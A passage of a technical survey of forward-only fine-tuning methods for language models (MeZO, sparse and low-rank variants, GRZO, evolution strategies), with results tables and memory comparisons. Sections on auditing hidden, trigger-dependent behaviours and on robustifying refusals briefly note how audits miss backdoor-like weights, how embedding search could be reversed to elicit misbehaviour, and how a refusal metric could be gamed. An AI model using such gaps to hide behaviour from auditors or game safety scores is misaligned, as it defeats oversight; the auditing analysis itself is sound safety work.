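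Liu and colleagues chose to perturb small weights after studying how MeZO fails. They estimated a gradient from 16 examples and took a step along it. The step lowered the loss on those examples 90% of the time, but on 16 other examples only about half the time. When accuracy later collapsed during training, they continued training only the smallest fifth of the weights, and accuracy recovered. They concluded that noise in the gradient estimate does more damage to large weights.

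The recovery is reasonable evidence for perturbing small weights, but the held-out result may only reflect the small batches. If the gradients of two batches have a cosine of 0.1, the slopes of their losses along a random direction have the same sign 53% of the time, even if both slopes are measured exactly.

Wang, Chen and Tang (2026), in *CurvZO*, object to choosing small weights. The random perturbation has the same absolute size for every weight, so it changes small weights by a much larger proportion, which they argue makes the estimates noisier. This objection looks weak for small steps, where the variance depends on the gradient and the number of weights, not on the weights' size. It could matter for larger steps, where curvature also affects the estimates. Wen and colleagues' measurements also count against the objection, because the smallest weights held more of the gradient than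 a random subset and gave better scores on both models.

CurvZO chooses weights using only the slopes that training measures anyway. After each probe (one measurement with perturbed weights), the simplest version gives weight i a score equal to the squared slope times vᵢ². A weight scores highly if it moved a lot and the loss changed a lot. If the mask includes weight i with probability πᵢ, its score averages

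πᵢ Σⱼ πⱼgⱼ² + πᵢ(3 − πᵢ)gᵢ²

Only the second term depends on the weight's own gradient, and it is usually very small. When every π is 1, the average is ‖g‖² + 2gᵢ². Even a weight with a thousandth of the model's total squared gradient would score only 0.2% higher on average than a weight with zero gradient.

The experiments therefore score whole tensors, such as a layer's attention matrix, and smooth the scores over many steps. The program perturbs each tensor with probability proportional to the square root of its score, which minimises a bound on the variance for a given budget. It then divides by that probability to keep the estimate unbiased. The scores are crude because each is the squared slope times the tensor's share of the perturbation's squared length, so a tensor's size raises its score.

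Even so, CurvZO did better than MeZO on most tasks. With 1,000 training examples per task, OPT-2.7B averaged 66.8% over eight tasks with CurvZO, 64.2% with MeZO and 72.2% with backpropagation. CurvZO used no more memory than MeZO on this model, and it reached MeZO's accuracy in about half as many steps on the two tasks whose training curves Wang and colleagues plot. They acknowledge that scoring each tensor separately ignores interactions between tensors.

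### Sampling layers and scaling blocks

Perturbing fewer layers saves time even when it doesn't improve the estimate. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Universally Empowering Zeroth-Order Optimization via Adaptive Layer-wise Sampling*, timed MeZO on OPT-6.7B and found that generating perturbations and updating weights took about 46% of each step. Their method, AdaLeZO, does this work for only a few layers at a time.

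For each layer, AdaLeZO keeps a running average of the absolute slopes from steps that perturbed it. Layers with higher averages are more likely to be selected, and a small part of the probability is split equally among all layers so that none drops out for good. AdaLeZO then draws K layers at random with replacement. If a layer has probability pₗ on each draw and is drawn nₗ times, AdaLeZO multiplies that layer's part of the estimate by nₗ/(Kpₗ). Since nₗ averages Kpₗ, the estimate has the right mean.

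The weight 1/(Kpₗ) can be very large for a layer with a low probability, so AdaLeZO caps it. In tests on LLaMA-2-7B, a cap of 4 worked best. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 74.4% to 70.0% with a much looser cap, and removing the reweighting also lowered accuracy. But a cap of 4 brings back the bias. If K is a fifth of the number of layers, a layer with an average chance of selection should have a weight of 5, so the cap shrinks the updates to that layer and to every layer with a lower chance.

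AdaLeZO mainly improves speed. On OPT-6.7B it processed 7,728 tokens a second, compared with MeZO's 4,501, with nearly the same average accuracy over 11 tasks (67.87% and 67.80%). On LLaMA-3.1-8B it averaged 76.8%, against 76.3% for MeZO. Choosing layers adaptively beat choosing them at random by 2.12% on average, which fits the calculation that random layer masks give slightly noisier estimates than dense perturbations.

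A trainer can also perturb every weight but use larger perturbations in some parts of the model. In *Learning a Zeroth-Order Optimizer for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) attach a tiny neural network to each block of weights (LLaMA-8B has 291 blocks). The network sets the size of the block's perturbation from the latest losses, the previous size, and the mean and variance of the block's weights. This gave a lower training loss than the strongest competing method in 23 of 28 combinations of model and task, and accuracy improved by an average of 2.5% across the 28. The small networks must first be trained with backpropagation, but only once for each base model. Fine-tuning that model afterwards requires only forward passes.

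### Low-rank perturbations

Low-rank methods can perturb every weight in a matrix while drawing far fewer random numbers than there are weights. *Enhancing Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning for Language Models with Low-Rank Structures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such method, LOZO. For a weight matrix with *a* rows and *b* columns, LOZO draws two random matrices, *U* with *a* rows and *V* with *b* rows, each with *r* columns, where *r* is typically 2, 4 or 8. It perturbs the weights along *UV*ᵀ and estimates the gradient by multiplying the measured slope by *UV*ᵀ/*r*. When the step is small, the mean of this estimate is close to the true gradient. With *r* = 2, an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix needs about 33,000 random numbers instead of 67 million.

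Chen and colleagues argue that low-rank perturbations suit language models because the gradients in fine-tuning are also close to low-rank. They show that a few directions account for most of the gradient in the attention matrices of OPT-1.3B. However, nothing makes a random low-rank matrix line up with those directions. With r = 1, the estimate for an a × b gradient matrix G has a mean squared length of (a + 2)(b + 2)‖G‖², compared with (ab + 2)‖G‖² for dense perturbations. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, the low-rank value is 0.2% larger, so the low-rank estimate is very slightly noisier.

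LOZO also keeps V fixed for 50 or 100 steps while drawing a new U at each step. During those steps it searches only a fraction r/b of the matrix's dimensions, but a random V also captures only r/b of the squared gradient on average, so the cosine stays the same, as it does for a random fixed mask. Any benefit of fixing V must therefore come from something other than a better cosine. Chen and colleagues suggest that staying in one subspace for a while prevents abrupt changes to the model. Fixing V also reduces the memory needed to store momentum (a running average of past updates). Training RoBERTa-large with momentum took 2.84 gigabytes with LOZO and 5.89 with MeZO.

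On OPT-13B with 1,000 examples per task, LOZO beat MeZO on nine of 11 tasks, tied on one and lost on one. The averages were 70.6 for LOZO, 68.8 for MeZO and 72.5 for backpropagation.

In *RoZO*, Song and Li (2026) criticise LOZO for choosing its subspaces at random. Their method trains a LoRA adapter BA and perturbs it only in ways that small changes to B and A could produce, which have the form BΔA + ΔB A with random ΔA and ΔB. It then returns the updated adapter to its original rank. Although the paper's title refers to black-box models, the method needs forward-only access because it changes adapter weights.

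RoZO searches about r(a + b) dimensions per matrix instead of ab, which Song and Li use to derive a tighter bound on the variance. The rule for fixed subsets still applies, so the smaller space improves the cosine with the full gradient only if it holds more than its share of that gradient. The reported gains over LOZO are mostly small. On OPT-13B, RoZO scored higher on all 11 tasks, but by less than one point on nine. On every task, the MeZO and LOZO scores in that comparison are within 0.1 of those Chen and colleagues published, so they may not come from new runs under the same conditions.

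### Which weights the probes reach

A trainer can lower the loss by adjusting any of many subsets of weights, but an auditor needs to find the weights behind a particular behaviour.

Suppose a hidden behaviour depends on one weight, and each probe perturbs a new random 1% of the weights. The chance that 50 probes all miss that weight is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. With 300 probes it is about 5%. If the auditor instead perturbs the same random 1% every time, there is a 99% chance that the weight is not among them, and then no number of probes will find it.

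The odds of revealing the behaviour depend heavily on how many weights could reveal it. If changing any one of 100 weights is enough, a single probe has a 63% chance of changing at least one of them. If the auditor has to change two particular weights together, only one probe in 10,000 does so, and 300 probes have a 3% chance of including one that changes both.

A probe must perturb an important weight to detect it, but perturbing it doesn't guarantee detection. The change may be too small or in the wrong direction, or the other perturbed weights may hide its effect. Suppose the auditor measures slopes, and the important weight accounts for 1% of the squared gradient, which would be an enormous share for one weight. If the rest is spread evenly across the model, the typical slope is only 1.4 times larger in probes that include the weight. About three probes in 300 would include it, and they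 would be almost impossible to pick out.

Fifty random 1% masks together touch about 40% of the weights but test only 50 directions. Direction coverage is the share of the relevant weight change, measured by squared length, that lies in the span of the perturbations tried. If the behaviour requires a specific combination of changes across the whole model, 50 random directions, sparse or dense, cover on average 50/d of it, where d is the number of weights. For 7 billion weights, this is less than one part in 100 million.

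Missed weights also make confidence intervals misleading. Suppose that changing the important weight always switches the behaviour on, so the behaviour's average rate over all possible 1% probes is 0.01. In 60% of audits with 50 probes, every probe misses that weight and all 50 readings are zero. The usual 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, then runs from zero to zero. It looks extremely precise only because every probe missed the important weight. Over many 50-probe audits, the interval contains the true rate only about 39% of the time.

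The zero-count bound is safer because finding no hits in 50 probes only puts the rate below 5.8%, which is consistent with the true value of 1%. However, if the auditor reuses one mask, the bound applies only to perturbations within that mask.

Estimates of the gradient's length have the same problem. Suppose ‖g‖² is 1 and a single weight accounts for 0.9 of it. If 50 sparse probes all miss that weight, then even after dividing by p, the auditor will estimate ‖g‖² at about 0.1, with an interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.16. Dense perturbations are better for measuring the gradient's length because every probe includes every weight.

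Selecting weights by their effect on a task can make the coverage problem worse. Wen and colleagues build their mask from 128 examples of the task. If a model misbehaves only after a rare phrase that appears in none of those examples, the activations that respond to the phrase may stay small. The weights that multiply those activations would then get low scores and be left out of the mask. Similarly, the mathematics result from the Fisher study shows that 0.1% of the weights can support most of the learning on one task, but a safety behaviour could still depend on the other 99.9%.

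Giving every layer some chance of selection helps, but an unlikely layer can still go unselected for many steps. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and the program shares 10% of the probability equally among them and makes six draws per step. A layer that gets almost nothing from the other 90% has about a 0.3% chance of selection on each draw, so the chance that the program never selects it in 50 steps is about 39%. After 300 steps, that chance is below 1%.

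An auditor who also has the original model can choose a much better subspace. If fine-tuning used a rank-64 LoRA adapter on an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, the difference between the old and new weights has only 64 independent row directions and 64 independent column directions. Perturbations built from these directions span a subspace of 64 × 64 = 4,096 dimensions instead of 67 million, and this subspace contains the entire change that fine-tuning made to the matrix. The auditor would still need other probes for behaviour the original model already had, because that behaviour may depend on weight directions outside the subspace.

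## Fine-tuning with pairs of forward passes

A trainer can fine-tune a whole language model using only the two-point estimator, by comparing the loss at two nearby weight settings and moving the weights towards the better one. MeZO made this practical for large models in 2023. It needs about as much memory as running the model, but it takes many more steps than backpropagation and usually ends with lower scores.

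### One step of MeZO

Each step starts with a batch of training examples and a random seed, a number from which a random number generator always produces the same sequence. In the algorithm that Malladi and colleagues give, the program then does the following:

1. Start the generator from the seed, draw the noise z, and add μz to the weights.
2. Run the model on the batch and record the loss L₊.
3. Restart the generator from the same seed, which produces the same z, and subtract 2μz.
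4. Run the model on the same batch and record the loss L₋.
5. Restart the generator and add μz, which puts the weights back where they began.
6. Compute the slope c = (L₊ − L₋)/(2μ).
7. Restart the generator once more and subtract ηcz from the weights, where η is the learning rate.

With μ = 0.001, losses of 0.7012 and 0.7004 give a slope of 0.4. With η = 10⁻⁶, a weight whose entry in z is 1.5 falls by 6 × 10⁻⁷.

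The noise is as large as the model, but the program never stores it. Four times per step, it draws each entry when needed, uses it and discards it. It also keeps nothing for a backward pass, so it can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them. It stores no gradient and no running averages like Adam's. Drawing the noise for a whole weight matrix at once is faster in practice, but adds as much memory as the largest matrix takes, which is 0.86 gigabytes for OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion weights.

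The same trick lets a trainer save a whole run in a small file. Anyone with the starting weights, the seed and the slope from each step can rebuild the final model without the training data or any forward passes. For 20,000 steps at two bytes per slope, the file is about 40 kilobytes, compared with 38 megabytes for a LoRA adapter for OPT-66B. An auditor who obtained such a file would know 20,000 directions, and the entire weight change would be a combination of them, apart from rounding.

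The score can be something other than a loss, such as accuracy. Malladi and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large, a model with 350 million weights, directly on accuracy. It reached 92.7% on a sentiment task, close to the 93.3% from training on the usual loss. On TREC, where the model sorts questions by type, it reached only 68.6%, compared with 94.3% from the loss and 32.0% before training. Accuracy on a batch changes only when at least one answer switches between right and wrong, so it probably provides much less information per step than the loss.

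### The 2023 results

The main experiments used OPT, a family of open-weight models from Meta. For each of 11 tasks, Malladi and colleagues trained OPT-13B on 1,000 examples, using either 20,000 steps of MeZO or 625 steps of Adam on all weights. MeZO used about a twelfth of the memory, and on seven tasks it came within one point of Adam or beat it.

That count somewhat favors MeZO because it takes the best of three versions on each task: training all weights, training a LoRA adapter, and training a prefix (extra vectors that the model reads before the prompt). Training all weights with MeZO alone came within a point of Adam on six tasks. Adam also did badly on two of the seven. On ReCoRD, a reading task, it scored 74.1, below the untrained model's 81.2 and MeZO's 81.7. MeZO trailed Adam by 3 to 14 points on the other four tasks.

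With one 80-gigabyte GPU, MeZO could train a model with 30 billion weights, while Adam could train one with 2.7 billion. At 30 billion weights, a MeZO step was 7.74 times as fast as an Adam step and used an eighth as many GPUs. MeZO took 32 times as many steps, so it used about half as many GPU-hours as Adam but took about four times as long. Malladi and colleagues caution that these times depend heavily on the implementation.

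### Why a nearly random step can still lower the loss

With 7 billion weights, one random direction typically has a cosine of 0.000012 with the gradient. Under classical theory, training with such steps should take billions of times as long as ordinary gradient descent. But MeZO took only thousands of steps, which Malladi and colleagues attribute to the shape of the loss.

Suppose the trainer takes a step of −η(g·z)z, where g is the gradient, and H holds the second derivatives of the loss. To second order, the loss changes by

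−η(g·z)² + (η²/2)(g·z)² z·Hz

The first part is the gain from going downhill. The second is the harm from curvature, since a long step can overshoot and climb the other side of a valley. Averaging over Gaussian z gives

−η‖g‖² + (η²/2)[‖g‖² tr(H) + 2g·Hg]

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the curvatures along all axes. If λ is the largest curvature, the effective rank is r = tr(H)/λ. The harm is then at most (η²/2)λ(r + 2)‖g‖². With the best learning rate, 1/(λ(r + 2)), the loss falls by at least ‖g‖²/(2λ(r + 2)) on average. The same argument for an exact gradient step guarantees a fall of ‖g‖²/(2λ), so the random step is slower by a factor of r + 2.

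If the loss curved equally in every direction, r would equal the number of weights and training would be impractically slow. But if one direction has a curvature of 100 and the curvatures of all the others add up to 900, r is 10 and the slowdown is 12, however many weights there are. Almost all of the step is sideways movement, but this does little harm because the loss is nearly flat in most sideways directions.

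Malladi and colleagues prove a version of this for noisy batches, with a slowdown proportional to r. They assume that the effective rank is low throughout the region a step might reach, not just at the current weights. They also prove a stronger result, that training reaches the minimum at a rate that depends on r, under two further assumptions. The squared gradient must be at least proportional to the excess loss, so that training can't stall on a plateau, and the noise between batches must shrink as the loss approaches its minimum.

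Nobody has confirmed that large language models have a low effective rank, which is the main assumption. Malladi and colleagues say that measuring it would take too much computation, so they rely on studies of other networks in which most curvatures were close to zero. Their own tests give some indirect evidence, since MeZO converged at similar rates whether it trained all the weights, a LoRA adapter or prefixes. If training time were proportional to the number of weights, LoRA should be thousands of times faster for OPT-66B, because it trains 19 million weights instead of 66 billion.

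The assumption is more plausible when the task resembles pretraining, which is why the prompt matters. A trainer can turn a sentiment task into text completion by adding "It was" after each review and comparing the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". A pretrained model usually gives the fitting word a higher probability already, so fine-tuning has little left to change. The theory treats this as if the model had already trained on the task for many steps. In preliminary experiments, MeZO worked only with prompts.

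The wording of the training examples might also affect accuracy. Long, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OAT-Rephrase*, gave GPT-4o the MeZO paper and had it reword training examples to suit the method, while a second model checked that the meaning stayed the same. With the reworded examples, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B trained with MeZO rose from 66.1% to 71.4% on CB, a test of whether a speaker is committed to a claim, and from 58.5% to 61.4% on RTE. This is weak evidence, because these are single runs with one random seed, and the CB scores are consistent with a test set of 56 examples, in which case the gain would be three more correct answers.

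With a low effective rank, the sideways movement is harmless to the training loss, but it could still change behaviour that the training examples don't cover, such as refusing dangerous requests. A trainer would have to test such behaviour separately.

### One direction for each example

By 2026 researchers had published many variants of MeZO, including the sparse and low-rank ones above. *GRZO* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) introduced group-relative zeroth-order optimization, which gets more information than MeZO from the same two forward passes. MeZO perturbs the weights in one direction and averages the loss over the batch, whereas GRZO gives each example its own direction.

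Doing this naively would take a separate copy of the model for each example. GRZO instead draws one matrix U of random +1s and −1s for each weight matrix, and gives each example two lists of random signs, one for the matrix's rows and one for its columns. Flipping the signs of U's rows and columns according to these lists produces a different perturbation for each example. The program can apply each perturbation without building its matrix. It flips the signs of the layer's inputs according to one list, multiplies them by U, flips the signs of the results according to the other, and adds them, scaled by μ, to the layer's normal output.

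Example i then has its own loss difference, δᵢ = Lᵢ₊ − Lᵢ₋. GRZO divides each difference by the standard deviation of all the differences in the batch, multiplies it by that example's direction, and averages the results to get the update. The division comes from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Dividing keeps the size of the update steady when the scale of the losses changes. In a small test network, rounding the weights to 4 bits made the loss differences about four times as large. MeZO's updates grew by that factor too, while GRZO's stayed the same size.

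The extra directions help only if the examples' gradients point in similar directions. If the gradients of two examples have an average cosine of C, a batch of B examples is equivalent to about CB + (1 − C) directions. Tan and colleagues measured C = 0.83 on one block of Llama3-8B with 218 million weights, so 16 examples were equivalent to about 13 directions. They also compared single estimates with the exact gradient for that block. With 16 examples, the average cosine was 0.000053 for MeZO and 0.000245 for GRZO. The expected absolute cosine for a random direction in 218 million dimensions is 0.000054, so MeZO's estimate was about as good as a single random direction allows. GRZO's average cosine was 4.6 times as large, but its estimate was still almost perpendicular to the gradient.

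Tan and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and OPT-13B for 20,000 steps on each of nine tasks, with three random seeds. FZOO, the strongest earlier method they tested, uses several directions per step but needs an extra forward pass for each one. These are the average scores over the nine tasks:

| Method | Llama3-8B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|
| MeZO | 75.6 | 67.9 |
| FZOO | 76.5 | 70.0 |
| GRZO | 78.6 | 70.5 |
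| LoRA with backpropagation | 80.6 | 73.8 |
| Adam on all weights | 84.7 | 78.4 |

On Llama3-8B, GRZO closed about a third of the gap between MeZO and Adam. Its peak memory was 17.82 gigabytes, compared with 17.74 for both MeZO and running the model without training, and each step took 23% longer than MeZO's. GRZO needs fairly large batches because a standard deviation estimated from only a few loss differences is unreliable. Training diverged with four examples per batch, was unstable with eight, and ran smoothly with 16 or more.

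These runs also make MeZO's 2023 results look weaker. With OPT-13B, Adam scored 80.9 on RTE and 94.6 on CB, compared with 70.8 and 83.9 in the 2023 paper. The MeZO scores hardly changed. MeZO on all weights comes within a point of this stronger Adam baseline on only two of the nine tasks.

### Memory and time against backpropagation

The twelvefold memory saving compares MeZO with a form of backpropagation that uses more memory than necessary. Malladi and colleagues left out activation checkpointing, which stores the intermediate results of only some layers and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. Most people who are short of memory use checkpointing, and they often train a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights. *AGZO*, a later method, puts the usual saving from MeZO at roughly a factor of four (*AGZO*, 2026).

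A rough count of the arithmetic favours backpropagation. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, a backward pass takes about two, and recomputing the layers adds about one more. A checkpointed step therefore takes about four units and a MeZO step takes two, plus the time to generate noise. MeZO does less arithmetic in total only if it needs fewer than twice as many steps, and in the OPT-13B experiments it took 32 times as many. *Harmony in Divergence* (2025) reports that gradient-based fine-tuning does substantially better than zeroth-order fine-tuning in accuracy and GPU-hours. *Memory Savings at What Cost?* (Panchal, Choudhary et al., ICML 2026) compares ordinary backpropagation, checkpointed backpropagation, forward-mode differentiation and zeroth-order training. The two methods without backpropagation saved activation memory but needed more computation and took longer to converge.

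The memory MeZO saves over checkpointing depends on the model and the length of the text. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) calculates that for narrow models, backpropagation can take 24 times as much memory as MeZO, and that checkpointing reduces this to five times. For wide models the ratio approaches two, because the weights take up most of the memory and backpropagation also has to store a gradient of the same size.

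LoRA avoids most of that gradient, so it can bring the two methods very close in memory use. *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices* (2025) describes training LoRA adapters on an iPhone 15 Pro Max with checkpointing, weights decompressed only when needed, and activations stored in memory-mapped files. This took about as much memory as MeZO, converged much faster and produced better models. The researchers tested only that phone, and their method works poorly with long texts.

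*ZOIF* (2026) compares the memory used by gradient-based and forward-only methods for estimating how much each training example influences a model. On a Llama model with one billion weights, the gradient-based method peaked at 3.91 gigabytes. Checkpointing and moving activations off the GPU reduced the peak to 3.18 gigabytes but increased the running time from 3.5 minutes to 10. The forward-only method peaked at 2.96 gigabytes, only 7% less than the gradient-based method with those changes, and took about 3.5 minutes.

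For most fine-tuning, LoRA with checkpointing is the better choice if it fits in memory. MeZO or one of its successors makes sense when the machine can barely run the model, when activations from long texts would take up most of the memory, or when the available software can run the model but not differentiate it. It also makes sense when the score has no derivative, or when the job takes only a few steps.

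### Refinement after safety training

A few zeroth-order steps might also make safety training harder to disturb. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but small accidental changes to the weights or activations can weaken the refusals. Liu, Wu and colleagues measured this in *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) using HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct normally complied with 10.7% of the requests, but it complied with 25.7% after its weights and activations were rounded to 4 bits, which people do to run models more cheaply.

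Their remedy has three stages. They first train the model with ordinary gradients for 100 steps on safety examples. They then look for fragile layers by adding noise to one layer at a time and recording how much the safety loss rises. They do the same with rounding, and give each layer the score

S = S_noise + w S_round

where w sets how much rounding counts. This takes only forward passes. Finally, they take a few two-point steps on the layers with the highest scores, leaving the others alone.

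Gradient training can settle at weights where the loss is low but rises steeply nearby. Switching to the two-point estimator can help because it follows the smoothed loss, which takes nearby weights into account. Liu and colleagues define the robustness gap as the average loss after adding noise minus the loss without it. They prove that if the gradient is exactly zero, one sufficiently small zeroth-order step reduces the gap on average. We can infer little from this theorem about the size of the effect, because a real model won't have a gradient of exactly zero after 100 steps, and the largest step covered by the proof shrinks as the number of weights grows.

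The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with, according to the benchmark's own classifier:

| Disturbance | Original | After gradient training | After zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7 | 14.7 | 12.3 |
| Noise in the weights | 16.7 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
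| Moderate noise in the activations | 20.3 | 15.3 | 13.7 |
| Stronger noise in the activations | 25.7 | 21.1 | 19.9 |

Most of the improvement came from gradient training. The percentages fit a test of 300 requests, so the fall from 14.7% to 12.3% would be seven fewer harmful answers, well within sampling error. The largest fall, from 25.0% to 17.7%, came with a different classifier, Llama Guard 3, under 4-bit weights and activations. That is about 2.2 standard errors if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. Most of the changes were in the same direction, which is some evidence of a small real effect.

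Liu and colleagues also tested whether ten more gradient steps would do as well as ten zeroth-order steps. The zeroth-order steps gave lower average rates across the disturbances, so the gain doesn't seem to come from longer training alone. It's less clear that choosing fragile layers helps. With 4-bit weights, the HarmBench rate was 6.7% after zeroth-order steps on all layers and 9.0% after steps on the selected layers. With 4-bit weights and activations, the selected layers did better, at 12.3% compared with 14.0% for all layers.

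The refinement took 152 seconds after 1,147 seconds of gradient training, and its peak memory use was about a third of that training's. But the developer still needs enough memory for the gradient training.

### Changing the prompt's embeddings

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes TIDE, a method that changes the model's input for each answer without changing its weights. A language model turns every token of the prompt into a list of numbers, called its embedding. TIDE estimates how the toxicity of the answer depends on these numbers and moves them in the direction that lowers the toxicity.

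The program generates an answer and scores it with Perspective, a toxicity classifier whose scores range from 0 to 1. If the score is 0.5 or more, the program adds random noise to the prompt's embeddings, then generates and scores another answer. It does this for several noise samples (16 for Llama 3.1-8B) and estimates the gradient from one-sided slopes. It then takes a step of fixed length, keeping the new embeddings close in angle to the original ones, and repeats the process until the score falls below 0.5.

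Embeddings have far fewer dimensions than weights. The embeddings of a 20-token prompt for Llama 3.1-8B contain about 82,000 numbers, so an estimate from 16 random directions would typically have a cosine of 0.014 with an exact, noiseless gradient. That is still small, but about 1,000 times the cosine from one random direction in 7 billion dimensions.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested four models that had no safety training. The table shows results for GPT-2 Large on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, with three answers per prompt. The toxic rate is the share of prompts for which at least one answer scored above 0.5. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. The table includes two strengths of RAD, an earlier method that adjusts token probabilities using a learned reward model.

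| Method | Average highest toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| RAD, weaker setting | 0.209 | 12.0% | 5.50 |
| RAD, stronger setting | 0.134 | 4.6% | 7.21 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.53 |

The toxic rate of 0.3% is low partly because TIDE keeps going until the classifier used to measure that rate scores the answer below the toxicity threshold. The researchers therefore also scored the answers with a different classifier, Detoxify, and still found less toxicity than with the other methods at similar perplexity. One could test how much the gradient estimate contributes by generating the same number of answers from random nearby embeddings and keeping the least toxic.

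TIDE took up to about 9 seconds per prompt, compared with about 1 second for RAD. The user needs a provider that accepts embeddings or a copy of the model, because an ordinary chat interface accepts only text, although Saglam and Kalogerias call the setting black-box. Someone with that access could also reverse the search to find inputs that make a model misbehave. An auditor who did this would have to check the result with real text, because the altered embeddings in these experiments still decoded to exactly the original words, and typing those words into the model would not reproduce the altered behaviour.

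### Signs that training has gone wrong

A zeroth-order run can fail without any error message, and the final score may hide it. These are the main things to check:

- The steps are too large. The loss jumps and doesn't recover, or the model starts giving the same answer to everything. One extra forward pass at the unperturbed weights gives an early warning. The average of L₊ and L₋ exceeds the unperturbed loss by about (μ²/2) tr(H), and steps lower the loss only if η is below about 2/tr(H). With μ = 0.001, an excess of 0.05 means a trace of 100,000 and a limit of 0.00002. Differences between batches lower the limit further.
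- The loss is flat within its noise. If the loss varies between batches with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 100 steps has a standard error of 0.03, which would hide a fall of 0.01. The trainer should measure the loss on the same held-out examples before and after training, with several seeds. Tan and colleagues found that MeZO made no measurable progress on the training loss for RTE with Llama3-8B, although its final accuracy was 74.4%.
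- Rounding cancels the updates. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ and a slope of 10, a typical weight should move by about 0.000001, which is too little to change many weights stored in 16 bits. Counting how many weights have changed after a step will reveal this.
- The score rises because the model has learned the expected format. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, OPT-13B scored 46.2 before training and 84.7 after MeZO, but showing the untrained model a few solved examples in the prompt already gave 75.9. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning what an answer should look like. Safety scores have the same weakness. One of the measures that Liu and colleagues use looks for standard refusal phrases at the start of an answer, so a model could change its score by rewording its refusals.

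## Fine-tuning with populations of random perturbations

Evolution strategies (ES) score many randomly perturbed copies of a model and move the weights towards the copies that did best. Like MeZO, they need only forward passes, but they try dozens of directions per step instead of one. Researchers had long used ES on small networks. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used them to train every weight of language models with up to 8 billion weights, and reported better results than gradient-based reinforcement learning. Later papers dispute that comparison and find that ES can damage abilities the model already had.

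### One step of evolution strategies

Let θ be the weights, N the number of copies (the population size), σ the noise scale and α the learning rate. In the version that Qiu and colleagues use, each step goes as follows:

1. Pick N random seeds. Each seed produces a list of noise εₙ, with one normally distributed number per weight.
2. For each seed, add σεₙ to the weights, let this copy answer the training questions, and record its average score Rₙ. Then subtract the same noise.
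3. Normalise the scores. Subtract the population's mean score from each Rₙ and divide by the standard deviation, which gives Zₙ.
4. Move the weights by the score-weighted noise: θ ← θ + (α/N)(Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N).

Suppose three copies score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which normalise to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the noise on one weight was 0.8, −0.3 and −1.1 in those copies, the average noise weighted by normalised score is −0.78. With α = 0.0005, the weight falls by 0.00039, because the noise lowered it in the best copy and raised it in the worst.

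Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005 for their main experiments. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They trained on 200 questions for 500 steps, so if every copy answers every question, a run produces 3 million answers. Each copy always picks its most probable next token, so the copies' scores differ only because their weights differ.

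ES measure each direction on only one side, which would normally let curvature distort the estimated slopes. But curvature shifts the scores of all the copies by nearly the same amount, so subtracting the mean score removes most of its effect.

Thirty random directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions typically give a cosine of 0.000065 with the true gradient. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights, so it is surprising that 30 perturbed copies are enough. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may depend on relatively few dimensions, which is similar to the explanation for MeZO's success.

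### ES against GRPO

GRPO explores by sampling different answers from a single model, while ES explore by varying the model's weights. Qiu and colleagues compared the two on seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, allowing each method the same number of scored answers. They used the same settings for every ES run but tuned GRPO separately for each model. On average, ES raised Countdown accuracy by 36.4 percentage points and GRPO raised it by 21.4.

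Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the same ES method with another implementation of GRPO. They tested two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. The scores were within about 4 points of each other except for Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown, where GRPO led by 22.

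Two other papers ran both ES and GRPO on Countdown. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared the resulting weights, and *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) used both methods as baselines for a simpler random search. The table gives the percentage of Countdown questions that each trained model answered correctly. For Qiu and colleagues, the GRPO figures come from the runs with 30 answers per question.

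| Model | Study | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gan and Isola | 13.0 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gan and Isola | 27.5 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6 | 15.2 |
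| Llama-3.1-8B | Qiu and colleagues | 51.3 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gan and Isola | 10.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hoy and colleagues | 74.5 | 78.6 |

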